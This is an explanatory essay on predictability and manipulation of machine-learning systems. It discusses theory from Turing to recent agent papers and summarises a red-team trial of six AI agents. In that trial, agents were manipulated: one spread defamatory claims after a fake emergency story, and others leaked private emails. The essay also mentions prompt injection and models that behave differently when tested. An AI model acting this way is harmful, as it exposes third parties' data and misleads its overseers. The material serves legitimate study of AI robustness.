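# Can capable machine learning systems be both predictable and resistant to abuse?

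## What is being asked of learned systems

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Such programs can help decide who gets a loan or which bags a security officer opens, and people want them to behave as expected and to be impossible to trick. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014), an early statement of both demands, starts from the premise that an algorithm which takes over socially important work from people also inherits the requirements that society placed on those people.

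Bostrom and Yudkowsky model predictability on judges, who follow past precedent whenever they can under the legal principle of *stare decisis*. They argue that people need to know how a court will treat a contract when they write it, and that the law exists less to optimise society than to give citizens stable surroundings in which to plan their own lives. This is their answer to engineers who might find it odd to tie the future to the past when technology keeps improving. They say algorithms with comparable power should likewise be "predictable to those they govern". On this view, the borrower as well as the bank's engineers must be able to foresee what a loan model will do.

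The other demand is robustness against manipulation. A machine that scans airline luggage, for example, faces people who deliberately search for its flaws. One of them might discover a shape that, packed next to a pistol, stops the scanner from recognising the pistol. A scanner could do very well on ordinary luggage and still be fooled this way. Bostrom and Yudkowsky remark that this kind of robustness is nearly the only criterion in information security, while machine learning journals at the time seldom mentioned it.

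### How training produces behaviour

In conventional software, a programmer writes each rule, such as charging a fee if a suitcase weighs more than 23 kilograms. Nobody can write such a rule for detecting a pistol in an X-ray image, because the pattern of pixels changes with the pistol's angle and the objects around it, such as shoes and laptops. Developers therefore start with a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. They run an X-ray image through the model, compare its answer with the correct label, and use a training algorithm to adjust the parameters so that the error shrinks slightly. After many rounds over many images, the model's answers are mostly right.

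The programmers wrote the training procedure, which produced a rule that no one wrote. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* (2020), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, likewise states that the main operating logic of a deep learning system, which uses a neural network with many layers, does not lie in its program code. Someone reading the scanner's code would learn how it multiplies and adds, but not what it treats as a pistol.

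A language model is a learned system for text. It is trained largely to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. To write, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The training text includes many kinds of work, from translation to programming, so a model has to learn something of each to predict well. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligent AI, traces the unpredictability of general-purpose systems to this feature of their training.

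*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) gives two main reasons why a learned system can surprise people even if its parameters are frozen after training. The training examples may cover the range of possible inputs poorly, as when a scanner trained on holiday suitcases is used on musicians' equipment. Or the model may overfit, matching accidental details of its examples and missing the general pattern.

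### Four meanings of predictability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) asked what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. *Mystery Machines*, a UNIDIR article about the study, reported "significant ambiguity" on this point. The word "predictability" is used for at least four different things.

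The simplest requirement is consistency, which means that the system gives the same result when the same task runs again. Language models often lack it. They pick tokens by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services vary even at "temperature 0", a setting at which the model always takes the most probable token. According to the company's explanation, relayed by the programmer Simon Willison, a server handles requests in batches, and the batch size changes with the load and affects the arithmetic. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant code and got the language model Qwen3-8B to run deterministically.

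Engineers can therefore make a system consistent without making it accurate or predictable. A stopped clock always shows the same time, which is almost always wrong. A frozen image classifier can give a photograph the same label a thousand times, even if nobody could have predicted that label before the first run.

Predicting each action is a stricter requirement. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses this standard in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when they know its final goals. But someone who can predict a system's actions may still be unable to predict their results. For example, a person with the timetable of a fixed-time traffic light knows every change of colour for the day, but not whether the junction will jam at five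 o'clock.

People can also foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps. A marble that rolls into a bowl takes a different path each time but ends at the bottom, and a strong chess computer wins with moves its programmers could not have predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that for many systems it makes more sense to predict the outcome than the steps, since one reason to use AI is to get outputs that people would not have produced themselves. A firm that uses a language model to write a marketing speech may want surprising wording, but it also wants to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline and contain nothing offensive.

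People can know a system's average performance without knowing which cases will go wrong, so foreseeing failure is a separate ability. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, A to F, which all average 62.5% over a range of road conditions. A forecaster can largely predict A's performance from how winding the road is, and B's from fog. Predicting C and D requires both facts, and even both are little help with E and F. The owner of A can keep it off the roads where it does badly without knowing whether it would brake or swerve there, while the owner of E knows little more than the average. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which people can expect a system to work, and notes that a known envelope can make a system useful even when the system is not robust.

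The paper turns this into a number. Take all the forecasting methods that fit within some budget of data and computing power. Let each one state a probability *p* that the system will succeed in a given case, and record *v* = 1 for a success and *v* = 0 for a failure. With a standard penalty for bad forecasts, the Brier score, the system's unpredictability is

*Q* = the lowest average of (*p* − *v*)² that any of these methods achieves.

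Suppose a system succeeds 70% of the time, purely at random. The best forecast is always 0.7, and *Q* is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. More computing power cannot lower it. A system that always fails has a *Q* of zero, because the forecast "it will fail" is always correct. Predictability in this sense is worth having only alongside good performance, so the paper looks for the best trade-off between the two. Predictability also depends on who is forecasting. A car may be predictable to an engineer with ten thousand test records but not to its passenger. This matters for Bostrom and Yudkowsky's demand, which concerns the passenger.

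Reliability is a broader requirement than predictability. A reliable system behaves as required every time, even when conditions change, and fails only in ways that people can foresee and limit. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes the two because a system can be predictable without being reliable, for example if it always fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as separate dimensions of reliability, but do not cover deliberate attacks.

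### Four kinds of abuse

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "manipulation" for any deliberate exploitation of a flaw. "Abuse" is a better word for this broad category, defined here as any deliberate attempt to make a system act against the purpose of those responsible for it. "Manipulation" can then keep a narrower meaning, and the luggage scanner helps show why the distinction is useful.

Tampering changes the system's parts. A technician with access to the scanner's computer could overwrite its parameters or slip mislabelled images into the next round of training. Passwords and access logs help against the technician, but not against a passenger who never touches the machine.

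An attacker games a system by following the letter of a known rule while defeating its purpose, without altering the machine. If the scanner calls for a search whenever a bag holds more than a litre of liquid, a smuggler can spread two litres over three bags. This works because the smuggler can predict what the scanner will do. Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* defines a hack as a "clever, unintended exploitation of a system" that subverts its rules or norms, and applies the term to economic, social and political systems as well as computers.

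An attacker who uses an adversarial input exploits what the model has learned, which may not match any rule that someone stated. The shape beside the pistol is one such input. The best-known kind is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. A human inspector may notice nothing odd about it.

Manipulation, in the narrow sense, works on a target's beliefs, goals or picture of itself. A smuggler in a borrowed uniform can manipulate a guard by saying that a colleague has already checked the bag, but cannot manipulate the scanner beside the guard, which has no beliefs, goals or picture of itself. A language model that reads messages from airport staff and decides which bags to release would fall somewhere between the two. Attackers can use prompt injection against it, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as an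 email or a web page, so that it does something its user did not ask for. Whether this is manipulation or only an adversarial input made of words depends on whether the model has anything that functions as beliefs and goals, and people disagree about that.

### Intelligence, agency and self-awareness

All three words can suggest consciousness, but the dispute about reliability does not depend on whether a system is conscious. Functional definitions avoid the problem because they refer only to what a system can do. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* defines intelligence as "the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences". A chess computer has this ability in one narrow field.

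Agency means choosing actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. A language model that answers a single question has little agency. Developers give it more by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, and letting it run step by step until it finishes a task. Such a system is usually called an AI agent. *Keep the Future Human* describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents.

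A single scale may still be too coarse. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook surveyed how philosophers, biologists, social scientists, psychologists and AI researchers use the word "agency" and reduced their criteria to eight dimensions. Goal-directedness is behaving in ways that reliably bring about particular states of affairs across varied contexts. Autonomy is initiating actions without an outside prompt, and reflexivity is reflecting on one's own preferences, goals and reasons. The other five are structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence.

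Crook applies the scheme to a neural network that recommends videos and is rewarded in training for the time users spend watching. The network scores high on goal-directedness because everything it does serves that one quantity, low to moderate on autonomy because it acts only when a user opens the page, and very low on reflexivity. The scores are Crook's rough estimates, but they make it hard to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks.

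Self-awareness means having and using information about oneself and one's situation. A laptop that slows down when its processor overheats has a little of it. A language model that can tell whether it is being tested, and answers differently when it is, has much more. Neither example implies that the machine feels anything. Bostrom and Yudkowsky similarly distinguish sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, from sapience, which they say includes self-awareness and being a "reason-responsive agent". Of the two, sapience bears on reliability, because a system that responds to reasons may also respond to bad ones.

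### The claims in dispute

Some people hold that predictability conflicts with resistance to abuse, because an attacker who can foresee a system's decisions can plan around them. Chris Santos-Lang, who wrote *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011, first published in 2002), has defended neural networks partly by arguing that people are less exposed to hackers than machines are because they obey norms imperfectly. *FlyAI* (2024), which proposes feeding a living fly's responses into an AI system's decisions, asserts that a less predictable system is safer, and gives the example of hackers who worked out the seed, or starting number, of a system's random generator. This example is a good argument against guessable randomness, but it does not show that a system is unsafe if people can foresee its outcomes.

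A different claim is that intelligence and agency themselves make a system unreliable. The more ways a system can find to reach a goal, the harder it is to predict which it will take, and an attacker can try to persuade a system that weighs reasons. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), also by Yampolskiy, makes the strongest version of this claim, that unpredictability will forever rule out AI that is 100% safe. The paper accepts that people can make some predictions about the systems they design, and can therefore still aim for safer ones.

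Others reply that current systems have too little intelligence or agency for this argument to apply. If a scanner misses a pistol because its training images showed too few angles, the failure has nothing to do with goals or reasons, and more varied images may fix it. People who hold this view can accept that a system with a great deal of agency would be unreliable, but they deny that the failures of today's systems are evidence for that claim.

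## The argument that intelligence and agency limit prediction

On 20 February 1947 the mathematician Alan Turing spoke to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, an electronic computer he was designing. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. As *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, a page on the website Today in Science History, records, Turing said in it that people cannot expect a machine to be intelligent and also never make a mistake. He was defending machines against critics who had drawn a discouraging conclusion from mathematical results, some of them his own.

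### Infallible machines

In 1936 Turing proved that no computing machine can solve every precisely stated mathematical problem. For example, no machine can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a 0. Suppose a checker could read the text of any program and always answer this correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would stop without printing anything if the checker predicted a 0, and would print a 0 if the checker predicted that it never would. The checker would be wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

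A checker can still avoid wrong answers, but only if it sometimes gives no answer. The critics concluded that machines must be inferior to mathematicians, who can look for a new method when an old one fails. Turing replied that an engineer could let the machine occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods, and he thought it unfair to forgive their blunders but not the machine's. He added that the theorems set no limit on how much intelligence a machine can show if it isn't required to be infallible.

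So under the theorem, a machine must get some answers wrong or leave some questions unanswered, at least for problems as open-ended as this one. Engineers now use deliberate abstention as a safety method. The theorem gives no failure rate, so a machine that left one question in a billion unanswered would be consistent with it. It also concerns whether a machine is right, not whether people can predict what the machine will do.

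### Learning and obedience

Turing expected intelligent machines to learn, and he saw that this would change what their makers know about them. In 1948 he described networks of simple artificial neurons, connected largely at random, that a trainer would organise by switching connections on and off. According to Copeland, Turing imagined letting such a network run for a while and then breaking in as an "inspector of schools" to see what progress it had made.

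His 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, develops the comparison with teaching. An ordinary programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He thus distinguished understanding a machine's mechanism from predicting its behaviour. A schoolteacher can likewise guess which pupils will fail an exam without knowing how neurons work. Turing also suggested that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the strict discipline of computation, without becoming random or falling into pointless loops.

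In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. He argued that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master's actions instead of carrying out his wishes.

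The comparison depends on the philosopher having wishes of his own, but Wiener's main example of a learning machine has no apparent wishes. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, programs that learned checkers could beat their programmers, and Wiener concluded that the programs had escaped their programmers' fully effective control. The programmers could no longer foresee the moves, but the programs were still doing what the programmers wanted, which was to win.

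Wiener's other reason is speed, which applies even if a machine has no desires. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. However, a machine can work so fast that they understand it only after it has finished, just as a driver can react too slowly to avoid hitting a wall. Criticism that comes this late cannot prevent harm, even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operators.

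Wiener also noticed that learning can protect a machine. A board-game program that always weighs the pieces the same way seems rigid to its opponent, who can find a trick that beats it. If the program adjusts those weights after studying past games, the old trick may stop working. This learning makes the program somewhat harder to predict for both its programmer and its opponent.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that as a system becomes more capable, it also becomes more autonomous and people control it less. Wiener made a similar claim about intelligence and subservience. However, greater capability does not always reduce control. A modern chess program beats every human player, but its owner can close it at any time because it can only choose chess moves. Yampolskiy's claim is more plausible for AI agents that act in many settings.

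### Predicting a smarter agent

Wiener did not claim to have proved anything about prediction. Yampolskiy does, in *Unpredictability of AI*. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person and argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions, by working out what the system would do and doing it.
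3. Someone who can make the same decisions as the superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition nobody is that smart, so the supposition is false.

The conclusion that nobody can predict *every* decision means only that each person will miss at least one. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move with certainty when the rules leave only one legal move, and can often guess an obvious recapture. The argument doesn't show how often predictions will fail or whether the missed decisions will be the dangerous ones. Yampolskiy accepts part of this, saying that unpredictability does not rule out statistical forecasts that beat chance.

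Step 3 is also open to doubt. A patient person with enough paper and the code of a deterministic chess program could work out its next move by hand. It seems odd to call that person as good at chess as the program. If they are not, then someone can predict the decisions of a smarter system, and step 3 is false. If the person and the paper together do count as equally smart, the proof rules out only unaided prediction. In practice the calculation would take far too long, so Wiener's point about speed still applies.

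The proof applies only to systems smarter than people, but systems can also surprise people for other reasons. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, on a system that is less competent than a human overall but searches among options that humans handle badly. Its strategies could surprise people even while it lost to them. This seems to conflict with Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system.

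### Knowing the outcome without the moves

The usual reply to Yampolskiy is that people seldom need to predict every decision. Yampolskiy himself gives the standard example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose builders could predict only that it would try to win. Contributors to Arbital, a website that explains AI and mathematics, call this "Vingean uncertainty" after the writer Vernor Vinge. As a program becomes more intelligent, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final result.

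When a chess program gets better at finding winning moves, its moves become harder for a weaker observer to predict, because it finds more moves that the observer would have overlooked. The same improvement makes it win more often, so the outcome becomes easier to predict. Random moves would be just as hard to guess, but they would give the observer no reason to expect a win.

Forecasting an outcome confidently requires evidence about how good a system is at reaching its goal, as well as knowledge of the goal. Deep Blue was trying to win both of its matches against the world champion Garry Kasparov, but it lost the first 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997.

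Chess also makes the reply look stronger than it is elsewhere. The builders of a chess program can accept any legal route to checkmate, since a surprising sacrifice hurts nobody outside the game. *Unpredictability of AI* points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and claims that most of them are unsafe. Wiener gave an example in which high output was foreseeable but still ruinous. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsalable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

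The same difficulty arises for an AI agent that books travel. Its user may correctly predict that it will buy the cheapest ticket to Rome, but also cares whether it cancels another booking or gives a passport number to a dubious website in the process. The Deep Blue reply works when the system can reach its goal only by acceptable means, or when the goal covers everything people care about. Otherwise, people need to know something about the steps, though perhaps only which ones the system will not take.

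### Why an undecidable question can have answers

Some people base a more general argument on Turing's theorem. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends it from printing a 0 to any question about what programs do, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No method can answer such a question correctly for every program. They argue that if no method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever do something harmful, nobody can guarantee the behaviour of an AI system.

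But the theorem is about methods that must work for every program. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes Rahwan and Cebrian, who describe theoretical limits on verifying that "a particular piece of code" will always behave well unless someone runs it. The theorem does not establish such limits for a particular program. For example, a program that takes any positive whole number and repeatedly subtracts 1 until it reaches zero will always stop, because the number shrinks at each step and cannot shrink for ever. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and does not require running the program.

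It is hard to prove how some programs will behave. For example, a programmer can write one that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and stops if it finds one. Proving that this program never stops would mean proving the conjecture. But builders can write programs whose structure makes the proof easy, and reject designs for which they cannot find a proof, so they do not need a method that works for every possible program.

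Trained networks raise a different obstacle, which is the amount of computation needed to check them exhaustively. An ordinary image classifier performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops, and there are only finitely many digital images of a given size, so in principle someone could check its answer on every one. But a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 possible shades per pixel can take 256<sup>10,000</sup> forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Better methods of proof can reduce the computation by treating many images together.

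A proof also needs an exact statement of what the system must do. An engineer might prove that a luggage scanner's answer stays the same if each pixel of a certain image changes by less than 1%. It is much harder to state exactly what it means for the scanner never to miss a pistol, for the same reason that nobody can write the scanner's rule by hand. This problem is separate from Rice's theorem and would remain even if a perfect checker existed.

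A related argument draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. *Unpredictability of AI* cites a result by Israeli and Goldenfeld that weakens this argument. They studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and found that some irreducible processes become predictable when an observer ignores the small-scale details. Their result shows that an overall pattern can be predictable even when the detailed behaviour is not, though it does not show that this is true of AI systems.

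### Ruling out an action

The arguments so far concern an observer who knows the program or its goal. Users and regulators often know only how a system has behaved. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an observer can infer from past behaviour alone when an agent moves to a new environment.

The argument assumes that the agent has a world model, meaning an internal representation of what causes what, and always takes the action with the best average outcome according to that model. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the familiar environment. The observer has data on those effects but cannot see the world model. Several models may fit the data equally well but lead to different actions once conditions change.

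Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in the new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one action, whichever of the fitting models the agent has. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A medical AI chooses between treatments A, B and C. In the familiar hospital, 80% of patients have normal blood pressure, and among them A cures 90%, B cures 80% and C cures 20%. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient takes a second drug that brings blood pressure to normal. The observer wants to know which treatment it will choose there.

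The data do not show how the other 20% of the first hospital's patients would have fared if a drug had corrected their blood pressure. They may be less fit in ways that affect recovery. The AI's world model contains some belief about them, which could be anything from "A would cure none of them" to "A would cure them all". For a treatment that cures a share *a* of patients with normal blood pressure, who make up a share *p* of all patients, the cure rate that the AI expects at the clinic must lie between

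*a* × *p* and *a* × *p* + (1 − *p*).

For A this gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at the lowest and 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.92 at the highest. The range for B is 0.64 to 0.84, and for C it is 0.16 to 0.36. Even the lowest value for A is above the highest for C, so the AI will not choose C. The ranges for A and B overlap, so the observer cannot tell which of the two the AI will choose. The AI is therefore weakly but not strongly predictable.

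The result depends heavily on how familiar the new conditions are. The table repeats the calculation for different shares of patients who had normal blood pressure in the first hospital.

| Share with normal blood pressure | Range for A | Range for B | Range for C | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.855–0.905 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.19–0.24 | It will choose A |
| 80% | 0.72–0.92 | 0.64–0.84 | 0.16–0.36 | It will not choose C |
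| 40% | 0.36–0.96 | 0.32–0.92 | 0.08–0.68 | Nothing |

The paper's medical example, which resembles the last row, has two treatments, and 40% of patients are in the relevant condition. One world model that fits the data predicts success rates of 20% and 80% for the two treatments in the new environment, while another predicts 80% and 40%, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Data from several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the agent learns that some part of its environment has changed but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can never use the agent's past behaviour to rule out any action.

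Safety often requires only weak predictability. If C is the dangerous treatment, a hospital can accept not knowing whether the AI will choose A or B, as long as it can rule out C. This is a more exact version of the Deep Blue reply because it gives conditions under which people can rule out a bad step without predicting which step the AI will take.

It also changes the role of intelligence in the argument. Yampolskiy's predictor fails because the system is smarter, but this observer lacks data about the system's beliefs and would face the same limits with an unintelligent agent. An agent's competence helps the observer, who can use the agent's correct beliefs to narrow the possibilities. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the medical AI's beliefs to be slightly wrong, the range of its possible preferences widened.

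The theory normally assumes, however, that the observer records the same quantity that the agent tries to maximise. If the agent has learned a different goal in training, and the observer does not know how that goal relates to the recorded quantity, the observer cannot rule out any action. All these limits apply to inference from behaviour alone, and someone who could examine the agent's world model directly might infer more.

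### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, try to express the cost of agency as a single number. It uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information, written *MI*, measures how much of the uncertainty about one thing disappears when someone learns another. If *S* is what an agent observes, *A* is its action and *S′* is what happens next, then the agent's "bi-predictability" is

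*P* = *MI*(*S*, *A*; *S′*) / [*H*(*S*) + *H*(*A*) + *H*(*S′*)].

*P* is zero if the observation and action give no information about what follows. In classical systems it cannot exceed ½, because the shared information can be no larger than the uncertainty on either side, and so is at most half of their sum. In quantum systems the corresponding quantity can reach 1.

According to the paper's abstract, the bound is lower for systems with agency, but the proof gives ½ for them too. A simple example shows why. A robot sees a red or a green light, each half the time, and presses one of two buttons at random. A display then shows both the colour and the button. The light and the button carry one bit each, and together they determine both bits of the display, so *P* = 2 / (1 + 1 + 2) = ½. If the display shows only the button, *P* falls to 1 / (1 + 1 + 1) = ⅓, because the display no longer depends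 on the light's colour.

Hafez and colleagues would not count the first version of the robot as an agent. Their definition requires that observations do not fix actions and that actions affect what happens, which is true of both versions. It also requires the uncertainty about results given their causes to differ from the uncertainty about causes given their results. Both uncertainties are zero in any system with *P* = ½, so the definition excludes that value but sets no maximum below it.

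The measurements fit the general idea that acting reduces *P*. A simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, had a *P* of about 0.48, while trained programs controlling a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah had a *P* of about 0.33. The researchers then disturbed the robot in eight ways, such as by altering gravity or adding noise to its sensors. An alarm that combined *P* with three related measures detected 89% of the disturbances, while an alarm based on the robot's reward detected 44%. The combined alarm had a median delay of 42 measurement windows, compared with 184 for the reward alarm. These figures exclude runs whose readings were unstable before the disturbance began.

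*P* therefore looks useful for noticing that something has changed, but it does not measure what users mean by reliability. A luggage scanner that stops every bag containing a pistol and passes all the others has the same *P* as one wired backwards, which lets every pistol through, because both are perfectly regular. *P* can even be zero for a device that works perfectly. If a thermostat holds a room at exactly 20 degrees in all weathers, the temperature that follows has no uncertainty for the observation and action to reduce.

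The paper's experiments with language models are consistent with this. Hafez and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, hold long conversations with three larger ones under 34 combinations of conditions. *P* correlated with a measure of how similar the texts were in 29 of the 34 combinations, but with another model's ratings of answer quality in only 15.

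## The argument that agency and self-awareness make a system manipulable

Suppose a company keeps confidential records in an archive secured only by a mechanical lock. A thief can pick the lock or steal a key, but talking will not open it. If the company adds a guard, the thief can try lying to the guard. The guard may also notice a stranger using the finance director's key, which the lock cannot detect. The company could instead install an AI receptionist, a language model that reads messages, talks to visitors, checks the appointments diary and can unlock the door.

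The argument that agency and self-awareness are a weakness starts from the difference between the lock and the guard:

1. Manipulation works through a target's beliefs, goals and picture of itself.
2. A system with more of these offers a manipulator more routes.
3. A useful general agent must let new information and reasons change what it does.
4. It has no sure way to tell false reasons from true ones.
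5. So people can manipulate any useful general agent, and the more agency and self-awareness it has, the easier this becomes.

Premises 3 and 4 are enough to show that someone can mislead an agent that acts on reasons and cannot always spot false ones. The further claim in the conclusion, that agency and self-awareness make a system easier to mislead, depends on the other two premises and is harder to defend.

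### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups.

Some philosophers think that manipulation bypasses reason. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, for example, define it as hidden influence, which the target has not noticed and could not easily notice. This covers subliminal messages but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Others treat manipulation as trickery that gives the target a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation. This covers guilt trips but not plain nagging, which may involve no falsehood. A third group describes it as pressure that is stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. Noggle has tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both lead the target to make a mistake.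 Someone who is tricked believes something false, while someone who gives in to nagging acts against their own better judgement.

The argument fits Renzo's view of manipulation better than the view that manipulation bypasses reason. If manipulation bypasses reason, the thief does not exploit the guard's ability to weigh reasons, and a guard with better judgement would be no easier to manipulate. On Renzo's view, a manipulator makes us respond badly to our reasons by exploiting "our capacity to exercise our practical agency", which a lock does not have.

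People also use "manipulate" for objects, as when a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane or a thief manipulates the pins of a lock. But Cohen argues that the ordinary concept of manipulation involves the metaphor of operating a person as if they were a mechanism. A lock is a mechanism, so the metaphor doesn't apply to it.

Whether the AI receptionist has agency is disputed. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposes a practical test under which a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Knowing who the receptionist believes the visitor is helps predict whether it will open the door, so by this test it has some agency. Readers who doubt that a language model really believes anything can take "belief" as shorthand for this pattern of behaviour.

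### A trial with six AI agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a field trial of such receptionists, held in February 2026. It involved six AI agents, four running on the language model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, lasting memory, access to a chat server and the ability to run commands on its own virtual machine. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

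The paper reports eleven case studies, and five more in which the agents mostly avoided failure. Some of the eleven do not involve manipulation. In one, two agents worked out together how to download research papers. In another, a model provider's service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects.

Shapira and colleagues did not estimate failure rates because they wanted to show that serious failures can happen, and one example is enough for that. They also gave the agents more freedom than the makers of OpenClaw, the underlying software, recommend. The makers state in their security advice that these agents are not meant for use by many people at once. The results therefore show what can go wrong with a poorly protected agent, but not how often a well-protected one would fail.

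### False information

The simplest way to manipulate a target is to give it a false belief. The thief can tell the guard that a manager has approved the visit, or send the AI receptionist a forged message from the manager. The premises about openness and uncertainty are most convincing here. Managers do approve visits at short notice, so a receptionist that ignored all such messages would be useless, and a good forgery looks just like a real message.

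Shortly after the two weeks had ended, one agent in the study acted on a lie of this kind. A researcher posing as its owner told it a made-up story about an emergency, which included defamatory claims about someone, and the agent emailed the warning to its whole contact list and to others outside it.

Other leaks came less from false beliefs than from the agents' failure to consider who was entitled to the information. The agents carried out most requests from strangers that didn't look openly harmful. One gave a stranger records of 124 emails, most of which did not concern him. Another refused to reveal a social security number but then forwarded the full email containing it.

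### Flattery and guilt

The thief can also appeal to the guard's vanity or wish to please by saying that only an experienced officer would have the judgement to make an exception. Flattery can work on the AI receptionist even if it has no vanity, because training that rewards agreeable answers may leave it inclined to go along with friendly people. But flattery failed in the one attempt that Shapira and colleagues describe. A researcher praised an agent's technical ability while asking it to forge an email's sender. The agent refused, and it still refused when the researcher called the request an experiment or a harmless exercise.

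The same agent gave in to guilt. It had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained and then rejected every remedy as inadequate. The agent deleted the names from its memory files, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped helping people uninvolved in the dispute. Shapira and colleagues suspect that its training caused this, because developers reward models for being helpful and for responding to distress. They did not test this on a model with different training.

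The researcher's complaint was justified, so the agent had a true reason to make amends, but it mistakenly kept offering more long after it had done enough. This is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, which is about telling false reasons from true ones. A manipulator can also exaggerate the weight of a true reason, and an agent that checks only whether a claim is true will not notice.

### Threats and bribes

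Threats and bribes work only on something that acts as if it has preferences. A thief can smash a lock but cannot threaten it, because a lock does nothing to avoid being smashed. A thief can threaten or bribe a guard, who wants to stay safe and would like some money. An AI receptionist would be open to threats only if it acted as if it preferred some outcomes to others, for example by avoiding complaints or trying to stay switched on.

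Having preferences need not make an agent an easy target, though, because it can gain by being known never to give in. Suppose the thief threatens to break an expensive window unless the guard opens the door. Getting in is worth £1,000 to the thief, and breaking the window would cost the thief £250 in added risk of arrest. If the guard gives in with probability *q*, and the thief breaks the window after every refusal, the thief gains on average

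1,000*q* − 250(1 − *q*) pounds.

This is positive only if *q* is above 0.2. A thief who knows that the guard gives in less than a fifth of the time is better off not making the threat. So a guard with a reputation for refusing will seldom have to choose between opening the door and losing the window, though opening the door may look better on any one night.

The protection is weaker against bluffs. A thief loses little by making an empty threat, so it may be worth trying on a guard who gives in only occasionally. The same is true of bribes, since a thief who offers £300 keeps the money if the guard refuses. If the guard reports every offer to the police, the thief again has something to lose by being refused.

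A reputation also works only if the thief knows about it and believes it, and anyone can claim that they never give in. The company can make the claim credible by taking the decision away from the guard, so that only head office can open the archive at night. Threatening the guard then achieves no more than threatening the lock. The company could likewise give the AI receptionist no control over the archive door. Announcing that developers have trained it to resist threats would be less convincing, because nobody can tell from its training exactly what it will do.

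Threats can also be hard to tell from warnings. "If you keep that door shut, someone will get hurt" is a threat from the thief but a warning from a colleague who has smelled smoke. A guard who ignored every such statement would leave people in a burning building. But if the guard heeds warnings, the thief has a reason to disguise the threat as one. Commitment therefore helps against open threats but not against false information.

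### Assigned roles

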